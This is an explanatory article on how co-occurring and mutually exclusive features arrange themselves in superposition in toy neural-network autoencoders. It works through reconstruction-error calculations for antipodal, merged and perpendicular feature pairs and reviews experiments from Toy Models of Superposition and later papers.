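# How correlated and anticorrelated features change superposition geometry

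## Features, directions and co-occurrence

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 1,000 activations represents each input as a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. Interpretability researchers describe these points in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "contains a dog", and its value is zero when the property is absent. Networks seem to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions, so some features must share dimensions. Which features share them depends partly on which ones occur together in the data.

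### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work uses. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector wᵢ in activation space along which the network writes the feature's value xᵢ. The activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A text that is French to degree 0.8 and legal to degree 0.5 would be represented by 0.8 times the French direction plus 0.5 times the legal direction. A later layer can read feature i back by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the inner product is exactly xᵢ.

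The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks work this way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states it as an approximate equality over the inputs in the data. The field also has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron" but concede that this is slightly circular. Small synthetic experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

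### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network in superposition uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap but still allow the features' values to be read back. Prieto and colleagues formally define a group of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature's direction, and some decoder can recover every feature's value to within a set error.

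Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, meaning that the readout of one picks up the other when the other is active. Suppose the French and legal directions have an inner product of 0.2. A legal text in English, with a legal value of 1, then gives a French reading of 0.2. This happens only when the legal feature is active, so average interference falls as features become sparser. A feature's density is the probability that it is active, and a sparse feature has low density.

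Superposition occurs in language models as well as in small models. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models and found all of them in strong superposition, where a model represents all features and their directions overlap.

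### The toy model

Most of the evidence on how features arrange themselves comes from one very small network, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses it to h = Wx, and the columns of W are the feature directions. The same matrix, transposed, reads the values back. The model then adds a bias b, one number per feature, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

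x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs and features. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and many later experiments make it equal for all features. In the basic version of the data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 − S.

Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction has three parts:

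x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ )

The term with xᵢ is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. The learned constant bᵢ can be negative, which cuts off small false readings.

One early experiment trained a model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At a density of 0.2, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At a density of 0.1, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

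Without the ReLU, the model can do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear compression, which keeps only the m directions of greatest variance in the data. If the features are independent, the model can then store at most m of them. With superposition, the model can store more, but it needs sparsity and the ReLU to keep the interference tolerable.

### Reading a Gram matrix

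The matrix WᵀW in the formula is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of feature directions. A diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, which is near 1 if the model represents the feature fully and 0 if the model has dropped it. An off-diagonal entry is the amount that one feature, when active, adds to the readout of another. Rotating all the directions together changes W but not the Gram matrix, so the Gram matrix is convenient for comparing trained models.

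Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the smallest interesting case, with three features in two dimensions. The directions have length 1 and stand at 120 degrees to one another. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, the Gram matrix is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
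| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Set the bias to zero and feed in a few inputs:

| Input x | WᵀWx | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.7) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 0.25 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.92 |

When one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active, each lowers the other's output. When all three are active at the same value, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

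Positive entries behave differently because the ReLU lets their interference through. If features 1 and 2 had an inner product of +0.5, an input with feature 1 alone at 0.8 would give feature 2 a false reading of 0.4. A bias of −0.4 on feature 2 would remove the false reading, but the same bias on feature 1 would cut its true reading from 0.8 to 0.4. Trained models make this sort of trade-off. In the pentagon, where neighbouring directions have positive inner products, Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases and feature vectors lengthened to compensate.

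All three rows of the second table have the same Gram matrix, but the error ranges from zero to total loss. This geometry is an ideal way to store the three features if they never occur together, but close to the worst if they always occur together with similar values.

### Three things called correlation

Much of the theory leaves out this dependence. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 toy model with 10,000 features, on average 50 active at a time. They drew an on/off variable and a strength for each feature, all independently. This let them treat interference as random noise whose size depends on how many represented features are active, how strong they are and how much directions overlap on average, but not on which features are active together.

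Features of real data are not independent. Texts that mention December tend to mention Christmas, and a text in French is seldom also in Korean. This mattered to Elhage and colleagues because it could make it harder to identify the many neurons that respond to several unrelated features. If training grouped those features at random, the groupings would differ between models, and researchers could find such neurons by comparing models. But if co-occurrence decides the grouping, separate models may group the same features, and the comparison would miss these neurons.

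The word "correlated" causes trouble here, because the literature uses it for three different things:

- Co-occurrence: two features are active on the same inputs, whatever their values.
- Correlation of values: on inputs where both features are active, a high value of one goes with a high value of the other.
- Similarity of directions: the two feature directions have a large positive inner product.

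Co-occurrence and correlation of values are properties of the data, while similarity of directions is a property of the trained network and is what needs explaining. The statement "correlated features are correlated in the model" could be a substantial finding or an empty one, depending on what each use of "correlated" means.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, offer a formula that keeps the three apart. They study sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as sparse sums of learned directions, and they measure the average interaction between two learned features as a product:

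interaction = (inner product of the directions) × (probability that both are active) × (average product of their values when both are active)

The interaction is near zero if any factor is near zero and the others stay bounded. Two directions can therefore overlap heavily without interfering if their features never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams call this "unrealized overlap".

The last factor grows when the two values are correlated, but also when both are large. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 if they are independent and 1/3 if they are always equal, an increase of a third. Two features of density 0.05 are both active with probability 0.0025 if they are independent and 0.05 if they always occur together, which is twenty times as high. For data like that of the 2022 experiments, co-occurrence therefore affects the average interaction much more than the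 correlation of values does.

Experimenters can also vary how features' values are correlated without changing how often the features occur together. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, built two versions of a dataset from two pairs of features. In both versions, exactly one feature from each pair was active in each input, and all four combinations were equally likely. The two active features had identical values in one version and independent values in the other.

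### Correlated sets and exclusive sets

The 2022 experiments on co-occurrence use two kinds of group, and the sampling rules matter for everything later work has drawn from them.

A correlated set is a group of features that tend to be active together. In the 2022 data, a single random draw determines whether the whole set is active. With probability S, every member is zero. Otherwise, every member is active, with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with one set of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). The members of a set always co-occur, but their values while active are uncorrelated. An ordinary correlation coefficient that includes the zeros reflects both properties, and is about 0.74 at a density of 0.05.

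An exclusive set is a group of features of which at most one is active at a time. The 2022 paper calls this an "anticorrelated feature set". With probability S, every feature in the set is zero. Otherwise, one feature chosen at random takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the others are zero.

At the same S, therefore, each feature in a correlated set has density 1 − S, while each of the k features in an exclusive set has density (1 − S)/k. At S = 0.9, each feature in a correlated pair is active on 10% of inputs, and each feature in an exclusive pair on 5%. Sparsity by itself encourages superposition, so comparing the two kinds of set at equal S changes both co-occurrence and density.

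Both kinds of set are extremes, and most pairs of real features probably fall in between. December and Christmas, for example, often appear together but also often appear separately.

### Why sparse exclusive features look independent

The obvious way to find exclusive features in real data is to look for strong negative correlations, and for sparse features this does not work. Take two exclusive features, each of density p, and record only whether each is on (1) or off (0). The probability that both are on is 0. Independent features would both be on with probability p², so the covariance is 0 − p² = −p². Each indicator has variance p(1 − p). The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance:

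−p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

If two features each occur with probability p and never occur together, their correlation coefficient is −1 at p = 0.5, as expected for perfect opposites. But it is only about −0.05 at p = 0.05 and about −0.01 at p = 0.01, which most people would read as "no relationship".

No other pair of features with those densities can have a lower correlation. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017) gives −p/(1 − p) as the lowest correlation that two on/off variables of equal density p can have, for p up to one half. The highest is always 1. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), a paper on patterns of missing data, describes this limited range as a known deficiency of the correlation coefficient.

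Co-occurrence probabilities make the difference plain. For two features of density 0.05:

| | Correlation of on/off indicators | Probability that both are active | Expected joint appearances in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | −0.053 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| Always together | 1 | 0.05 | 500 |

Once p is known, the coefficient and the co-occurrence probability carry the same information. But the coefficient is harder to read for anticorrelated features, because all the values between "independent" and "never together" fall in a narrow range just below zero. It is better to compare the observed probability with p², the value expected under independence. Here the two are 0 and 0.0025.

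Even that comparison needs enough data, and it is hard to establish that two very sparse features never occur together. If two independent features each have a density of 0.001, they are active together on an average of one input in a million, and the chance that they never co-occur in a million inputs is better than one in three.

Co-occurrence may affect which features share space in a model's representation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that correlated features tend towards perpendicular directions and mutually exclusive features towards opposite ones. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between features that occur together can even help reconstruction.

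## What the reconstruction error favours: calculations for two features

Elhage and colleagues reported that trained models tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions and exclusive features opposite ones. Where correlated features could not be perpendicular, the models placed them close together, and merged them into one direction when space ran out. With only two features, the toy model is small enough to work out the error of each arrangement by hand. The results agree with most of these tendencies, but show that some hold only for features that occur together most of the time.

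### Three ways to store two features in one dimension

With one dimension, each feature direction is a single number, and the network stores h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and both are active with probability q, so each is active alone with probability p − q. The features are equally important, and their active values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bias is zero, so the reconstructions are ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h). Varying q while holding p fixed changes how often the features are active together without changing how sparse each one is.

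The calculations use four averages. A uniform value has an average square of 1/3. Two independent uniform values have an average product of 1/4, so their average squared difference is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/4 = 1/6. The smaller of the two has probability density 2(1 − t), so its average square is ∫2t²(1 − t)dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The simplest arrangement drops one feature, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The model reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The expected error is p/3, whatever q is.

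An antipodal pair has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative reading to 0 and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller value. For example, when x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, each too low by x₂. The mean square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the expected error is q × 2 × 1/6 = q/3.

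A merged pair has w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, and both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. When one feature is active alone with value x, its own output is x/2 too low and the other is x/2 too high, a squared error of x²/2, or 1/6 on average. When both are active, each output misses by half the difference between the values, and the squared errors average 1/12 in total. Adding up gives

2(p − q)/6 + q/12 = p/3 − q/4

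The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, while the merged pair makes its largest errors when one of them is missing. For features of density 0.05, the expected errors are:

| | q | Chance that one is active given the other | Antipodal, q/3 | Merged, p/3 − q/4 | One dropped, p/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Independent | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0167 |
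| Always together | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 |

If two features always occur together, storing them in opposite directions is no better than dropping one of them, while merging them into a single direction cuts the reconstruction error to a quarter. Storing features in opposite directions gives no error if they never occur together.

Merging beats the antipodal pair when p/3 − q/4 < q/3, which rearranges to q/p > 4/7, or about 0.57. The ratio q/p is the chance that one feature is active given that the other is. Sparse features must co-occur far more often than chance predicts to reach this threshold. For example, two features of density 0.01 that co-occur ten times as often as chance predicts have a ratio of only 0.1, and an antipodal pair still reconstructs them with far less error than a merged direction.

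PCA would also merge the two features here. If both weights are positive, the input to the ReLU is never negative, so the model is linear. The best linear choice is the direction in which the features vary together. Elhage and colleagues describe the collapse of correlated features this way, with the model keeping the principal component (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and discarding (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

*Toy Models of Superposition* explains superposition by splitting the expected loss by the number of active features. When features are sparse and independent, inputs with two active features are much rarer than inputs with one, so the one-feature inputs dominate the loss. On those inputs, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. This explanation does not cover two features that always occur together, because no input has just one of them active.

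### What moves the threshold

The 4/7 figure depends on several choices in the setup. One is the length of the antipodal directions. If both have squared length s, the error becomes

2(p − q)(1 − s)²/3 + q(2/3 − s/2 + s²/6)

With r = q/p, the best choice is s = (8 − 5r)/(8 − 6r). This is slightly more than 1 because longer directions make up for some of the signal lost when both features are active. Using this s raises the threshold from 0.571 to 0.582. For the merged pair, s = 1/2 is best at every q, so a similar adjustment doesn't help.

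The correlation of values matters more. Suppose the two features always have the same value when both are active. The antipodal pair then stores h = 0 and loses both features, while the merged pair reconstructs them perfectly. The antipodal error becomes 2q/3 and the merged error (p − q)/3, so merging is better when q/p exceeds 1/3. For independent on/off features, Shi and colleagues calculate an error of 2p² for the antipodal pair and p for dropping one feature. If the features are not independent, the antipodal error becomes 2q and the merged error is p − q, so the threshold is again 1/3.

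If the two features are equally important, dropping one never gives a lower error than the antipodal pair, because q cannot exceed p. Dropping the less important feature can give a lower error if their importance differs. If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, the antipodal pair has an error of (1 + I)q/6 and dropping feature 2 gives an error of Ip/3. Dropping feature 2 is then better when q/p exceeds 2I/(1 + I). When feature 2 is one-tenth as important as feature 1, this threshold is 0.18, so even moderate co-occurrence can make dropping feature 2 better than storing it in the opposite direction.

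A bias helps mainly when the model drops a feature, because the bias can set that feature's output to its mean, p/2, which lowers the error from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4. Merging gains nothing from a bias, since the merged pair already outputs half the sum for each feature, which is the best estimate for two interchangeable features when only their sum is known. With a bias, therefore, merging gives a lower error than dropping exactly when q > p², meaning that the features co-occur more often than they would by chance.

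A positive bias could offset an antipodal pair's low readings, but it would also give a false reading on every input where neither feature is active. When features are sparse, such inputs are so common that the best bias is tiny and hardly moves the threshold.

### Independent features that merge

Merging can beat the antipodal pair even when the features are independent. In that case q = p², so q/p = p, and merging has the lower error whenever the density p exceeds 4/7. At a density of 0.8, the reconstruction error without a bias is 0.213 for the antipodal pair, 0.107 for merging and 0.267 for dropping one feature.

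Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, reported this solution in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He calculated the expected loss exactly for two independent features in one dimension, without a bias, by integrating only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive. Besides the known solutions, he found a "confused feature" regime in which both weights are near 1/√2. It occurs when the features are dense and both are important. In their theoretical analysis, Elhage and colleagues had compared only three candidates: dropping the first feature, dropping the second, and representing both as an antipodal pair. They replied that they had not realized merging could be a solution without correlation.

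The regime depends on leaving out the bias. With a bias, merging two independent features gives the same expected squared error as dropping one of them, p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions of length 1/√2, with a bias of p/2 on each output, do better. Before the ReLU, the outputs are p/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 and p/2 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, and their expected squared error is the same as for merging. But whenever p is below 1, some of these outputs are negative, and the ReLU raises them to zero, which is closer to the true value. So with a free bias and equal importance, merging is never the best way to store two independent features with the same density p < 1.

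A shared direction is better evidence that two features occur together if the model has biases and training has found a good solution. Without biases, two features may share a direction only because they are dense.

### Side by side or apart

With more than one dimension, two features that always occur together can avoid interference if their directions are perpendicular. But the presence of other features may prevent this. For example, if six features are spread evenly around a plane, neighbours are 60° apart and no two features are perpendicular. A pair that always occurs together then has either positive interference, at 60°, or negative interference, at 120° or 180°.

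Let the two directions have the same squared length s, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. When the pair is active, the output for feature 1 is ReLU(s(x₁ + cx₂)), again without a bias. At 60°, c = 1/2 and the ReLU does nothing, so the average squared error is

1/3 − 11s/12 + 2s²/3

This is smallest at s = 11/16, where it equals 21/1152, or about 0.018. At 120°, c = −1/2, and the output is zero whenever x₁ < x₂/2. Integrating over the two regions separately gives

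1/3 − 41s/96 + 5s²/32

The minimum is at s = 41/30, where the error is 239/5760, or about 0.041. The same calculation for other angles gives the following errors per feature, averaged over the inputs on which the pair is active:

| Angle | Error at length 1 | Best length | Error at best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (merged) | 0.333 | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| 60° | 0.083 | 0.83 | 0.018 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
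| 120° | 0.063 | 1.17 | 0.041 |
| 180° (antipodal) | 0.167 | 1.22 | 0.146 |

At the best lengths, 60° gives less than half the error of 120°, and even merging the pair completely gives only slightly more error than 120°. But at length 1, 120° gives less error than 60°. The advantage of positive interference comes from adjusting the lengths. If two features are always active together, each can supply part of the other's signal, so the model can shorten both directions until the contributions add up to roughly the right value. At 120°, lengthening the directions restores some of the lost signal, but not the values that the ReLU has cut to zero.

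This only works if the partner is usually active too. At 60° and s = 11/16, a feature that appears alone with value x gets an output of 0.69x, and its absent partner gets a false reading of 0.34x. At 120°, the absent partner's reading is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. If the features sometimes appear together and sometimes alone, and the length is adjusted to that mixture, 60° is better than 120° only when the chance that one feature is active given the other exceeds about 0.68, which is higher than the threshold for merging in one dimension.

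The advantage of positive interference also depends on sparsity. If the pair were active on every input, a bias of +0.3 at 120° and a bias of −0.1 at 60° would give exactly the same error, about 0.017, because the two arrangements are then mirror images, with x₂ replaced by 1 − x₂. For a sparse pair, positive interference can be corrected with less error because it needs a negative bias, which adds no error on empty inputs, whereas a bias of +0.3 would give a false reading of 0.3 on every one of them.

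### From one pair to several

The reconstruction errors for one dimension also explain why features that occur together end up perpendicular, which the calculation for a single pair cannot show. Suppose that A and B always occur together, as do C and D, and that the two pairs are independent. All four features have density p. The model has two dimensions and places two features on each of two perpendicular lines. Features on different lines do not interfere, so the total error is the sum of the errors for the two lines.

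Placing A opposite B and C opposite D gives a reconstruction error of 2p/3. Placing A opposite C and B opposite D reduces the error to 2p²/3, because the features on each line are then independent. At a density of 0.05, the error falls from 0.0333 to 0.0017. The second arrangement puts A and B on different lines, so they are perpendicular. Merging A with B and C with D gives an error of p/6, or 0.0083 at this density, which is the lowest of the three only when p exceeds 1/4.

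For two exclusive pairs, the order is reversed. Placing each feature opposite its own exclusive partner gives zero reconstruction error, while placing features from different pairs opposite each other gives an error of 2p²/3. The two-dimensional models trained in the 2022 paper show both patterns.

An exclusive pair on its own has zero error at any angle of 90° or more when both features have length 1, because only one feature is ever active and the interference is zero or negative. The pair therefore doesn't need opposite directions, but they are useful because they leave the other dimensions free. This fits Elhage and colleagues' statement that anticorrelated features share a subspace "when superposition is necessary".

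### Whether training finds the cheapest arrangement

All these figures are for the best solution of a given type, and training may stop elsewhere. In the one-dimensional model, going from opposite directions to a merged direction requires one of the weights to pass through zero, where the error is at least p/3, the error from dropping a feature. The best antipodal pair always has an error below p/3, and so does the best merged pair whenever q is above zero. So there is a local minimum on each side of a barrier, and a model that starts with weights of opposite sign can stay in the worse minimum even if its features always occur together.

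McGrath saw pairs of minima like this in his loss surfaces, and noted that near a transition, far fewer starting points can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving between geometries. In their two-dimensional experiments, they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. With more dimensions, a direction can rotate around an obstacle, so the one-dimensional barrier does not apply directly.

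The calculations also assume equal densities and, except in the example with four features, that no other features interfere with the pair. In a larger model, one feature may overlap with dozens of others, and the bias that suits one overlap may be wrong for another. A pair's co-occurrence then shows how much error its own overlap adds, but not whether the model could have arranged all its features with less error.

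### Analytic theories from 2026

Several papers from 2026 analyse the toy model with many features at once, but they only partly drop the assumption that features are independent. Guo and colleagues come closest to the calculation above. In an appendix, they take a model that stores m features perpendicularly and add one more opposite an existing feature. For values between 0 and 1, interference between the two raises the loss by q/3, where q is the probability that both are active and 1/3 is the average error when they are. Storing the extra feature also lowers the loss by p/3 − p²/4. For sparse independent features, the increase is of order p² and the reduction is of order p, so they conclude that some superposition always lowers the loss. That conclusion depends on independence, because if the two features always occur together, the increase is p/3, which is larger than the reduction.

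Part of their theory also covers features that are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves the statistics unchanged. Every pair therefore has the same co-occurrence probability. This kind of correlation makes the number of active features vary more from input to input, which raises the loss in their expansion. But because all pairs are alike, this part of the theory cannot be used to predict which features should share a line.

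Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study instead when the toy model can recover exactly which on/off features are active. For independent features and suitable directions, they prove that it can do so with high probability when the expected number of active features is up to order m/log n. For directions that all overlap equally, they prove that it can recover every pattern of up to roughly √m active features. Because the second result covers every such pattern, it holds however the features are correlated, but it also does not favour one assignment of features to directions over another.

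In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from the feature directions instead of the data. They measure how much of a dimension each feature takes up, which is 1 for a feature alone on its line and 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair. They prove that if these fractions add up to m, the features divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group is spread evenly within its own. The proof does not require independent features, but the 3,200 training runs they used to check the premise had 1,024 uncorrelated features. Anticorrelated features that share dimensions appear in the paper only as motivation, and the theorem does not predict which features will form a group.

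Prieto and colleagues treat correlated features directly, with an argument based on data that varies mostly along a few directions. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe an earlier quadratic version of the toy model that has an explicit rule for dividing up the dimensions when features are independent. They say only that correlated features that are often active together may need to be separated or may help reconstruct one another, depending on the data and the training objective.

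## Synthetic experiments in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small versions of the toy model with two hidden dimensions to see how training arranges correlated and exclusive features. Each feature direction is an arrow in a plane, so one plot shows the whole model. They rotated the trained solutions to a common orientation before comparing them.

### Two pairs of features

The smallest experiment has four features in two correlated pairs, A with B and C with D. The features in a pair are always active together, but their values are independent. In the trained models, A is perpendicular to B and C is perpendicular to D. A plane has room for only two perpendicular lines, so each line holds one feature from each pair, pointing in opposite directions. For example, A may point right, C left, B up and D down. The earlier calculation for two pairs also favoured this arrangement when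 features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models of the same size on two exclusive pairs. Here the partners point in opposite directions, so A and B share one line while C and D share the other. Each line stores one signed number. On the first line, +0.6 means that A has the value 0.6, and −0.6 means that B has the value 0.6. The ReLU on each output separates the two cases, so the model can store all four features in two dimensions with no error, however dense they are.

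The paper does not report how dense the features in these four-feature models were. Density does not affect the best arrangement for exclusive pairs, but it does for correlated pairs, where perpendicular partners give a lower error than merged ones only at densities below about 0.25 (by the calculation in the previous section).

Anders and colleagues also saw exclusive features take opposite directions in a toy model they trained for their work on sparse autoencoders. Their data had two pairs of features, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). On every input, exactly one feature from each pair was active, and the two active features had the same value. The result surprised them because each feature was active on half of all inputs, and superposition usually needs sparse features. A commenter on their post pointed out that such data has only two dimensions, since x₁ − x₂ fully describes one pair and y₁ −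 y₂ the other. If the model had placed x₁ opposite y₁, the two would have cancelled out on a quarter of the inputs.

This result helps address a weakness of the 2022 comparison, in which, at the same S, exclusive features are also sparser than correlated ones. The features Anders and colleagues used were dense, but they still formed antipodal pairs with their exclusive partners.

### Three correlated pairs

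Two dimensions are too few to make the features in each of three correlated pairs perpendicular without heavy interference between the pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that the six feature directions form a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. They note that six independent features do not form a hexagon like this. Both cases have the same number of features and dimensions, so the difference must come from co-occurrence.

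Co-occurrence makes a hexagon more tolerable because when two neighbouring features are active together, their interference with the surrounding features mostly cancels. Neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60° apart, so directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5 with each neighbour. A feature active alone at 0.8 therefore gives both of its neighbours a false reading of 0.4. If one of those neighbours is a partner active at 0.6, the neighbour on the first feature's other side gets 0.4 from the first feature and −0.3 from the partner, which leaves a false reading of 0.1. The neighbour on the partner's outer side gets −0.1, which the ReLU removes.

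The interference within the pair is positive, so the outputs are 1.1 and 1.0 instead of the true values of 0.8 and 0.6. Shortening every direction to a squared length of 2/3 reduces the error, giving outputs of about 0.73 and 0.67. If the model has no biases, this length is the best for inputs with a single active pair, and the expected squared error is 1/18 (about 0.056). Merging each pair and spacing the three merged directions 120° apart gives an expected squared error of 1/12 (about 0.083). The hexagon therefore has a lower error than merging when the pairs are sparse enough that two are rarely active together.

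In some of the plotted solutions, a pair of features had merged, which Elhage and colleagues attributed to a failure of optimization. A merged pair in a trained model therefore does not prove that merging gives the lowest loss, because gradient descent may have got stuck there.

### The collapse experiment

Merging can also be the better solution. Elhage and colleagues kept the same six features, the same three pairs and the same two dimensions, and varied only the density. As the density rose, the pairs collapsed one after another:

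| Density, 1 − S (approximate) | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

When a pair with values a and b merges, the model keeps its principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards (a − b)/√2. Together these components carry the same information as a and b, but the discarded one holds much less than half of the signal, because the values are never negative and so add up in the sum and partly cancel in the difference. For independent values between 0 and 1, the average square is 7/12 for the sum component, 1/12 for the difference component and 4/12 for a single feature. If a linear model can store only one number for the pair, its error is the average square of whatever it leaves out, which is 1/12 if it keeps the sum, 4/12 if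 it keeps one of the features and 7/12 if it keeps the difference.

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the model reconstructs both features as 0.7 from the sum alone, with a squared error of 0.08. It gets 0.2 and −0.2 from the difference alone, which the ReLU turns into 0.2 and 0, with a squared error of 0.74. The difference shows which feature is larger and by how much, but little about how large either is.

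This explains which part of a pair the model discards, but not why the model discards it only at higher densities. The likely reason is that the hexagon's advantage comes from inputs with a single active pair. An active pair coincides with at least one of the other two pairs about 10% of the time at a density of 0.05, 28% at 0.15, 44% at 0.25 and 75% at 0.5.

On inputs with two active pairs, the merged arrangement can do better than the hexagon. Suppose all four active features have the value 0.5. The hexagon with squared lengths of 2/3 reconstructs the two features in the middle of the group perfectly but completely cancels the two on the outside, giving a squared error of 0.5. With merged pairs, all four outputs are 0.25, giving a squared error of 0.25. The hexagon's finer detail therefore becomes less useful as such inputs become more common.

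Even with all three pairs merged, the model is still in superposition, because it has three sums to fit into two dimensions. The solution becomes equivalent to PCA only at the highest densities. Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA becoming better as features become more correlated and superposition becoming better as they become sparser. Features that are both sparse and correlated produce mixtures of the two, such as the models with one merged pair and two intact ones.

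The experiment supports the claim about sparsity much more directly than the claim about correlation. Partners are always active together, so how often they co-occur on active inputs never changes. Their ordinary correlation coefficient is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p) at density p, which falls from 0.74 at p = 0.05 to 0.60 at p = 0.5. The pairs therefore merge as their measured correlation falls, which is the opposite of the expected direction. Testing the effect of correlation would require holding density fixed and varying how often partners occur together.

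Prieto and colleagues add that PCA does not always merge correlated features. In the 2022 data, every principal component carries a good deal of variance, and the only component that separates two partners is their difference, which a narrow model has too few dimensions to keep. They built a synthetic dataset of 12 features whose correlations form a ring, so each feature is most strongly correlated with its neighbours. The leading principal components of this data separate neighbours rather than merging them.

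An autoencoder with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the 12 features in a circle, as a linear model would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. So the balance between PCA and superposition depends on the model's width as well as on density. The circle also shows that PCA can leave correlated features side by side but distinct.

### The order of preferences

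From these experiments Elhage and colleagues draw what they call a kind of "order of preferences" for correlated features:

- If there is room, correlated features are perpendicular, with no interference between them.
- If they cannot be perpendicular, they are side by side, because positive interference between them does less harm than negative interference.
- If there is not enough capacity even for this, they merge and the model represents their principal component.

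Unlike correlated features, mutually exclusive features share dimensions with one another when superposition is necessary. They interfere negatively and ideally point in opposite directions.

"Preference" here means the solution that training reaches when it goes well. How much "room" a model has depends on how often its features are active as well as on how many there are. In the collapse experiment, the model went from placing features side by side to merging them, even though the numbers of features and dimensions never changed.

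The ranking of side by side above opposite also depends on two conditions. The calculations for two features showed that positive interference is better only if the model can shorten the directions to compensate and the partners occur together most of the time. The experiments meet the second condition by design, since the partners always occur together.

### How much the small models can show

All of these experiments use pairs of features that are either always or never active together, so they provide little evidence about the many real pairs that are only sometimes active together. The values within each correlated pair are also independent, though in real inputs they may well increase and decrease together.

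Working in two dimensions severely restricts the geometry, because a feature in a plane has only one line perpendicular to it. Making two partners perpendicular therefore largely fixes where everything else goes. A model with hundreds of dimensions has far more ways to keep correlated features apart, and may never need to place them side by side or merge them. Elhage and colleagues chose two dimensions because the results are easy to draw, and they describe their examples as representative experiments that illustrate striking phenomena. They did not sample systematically over numbers of features, set sizes and densities.

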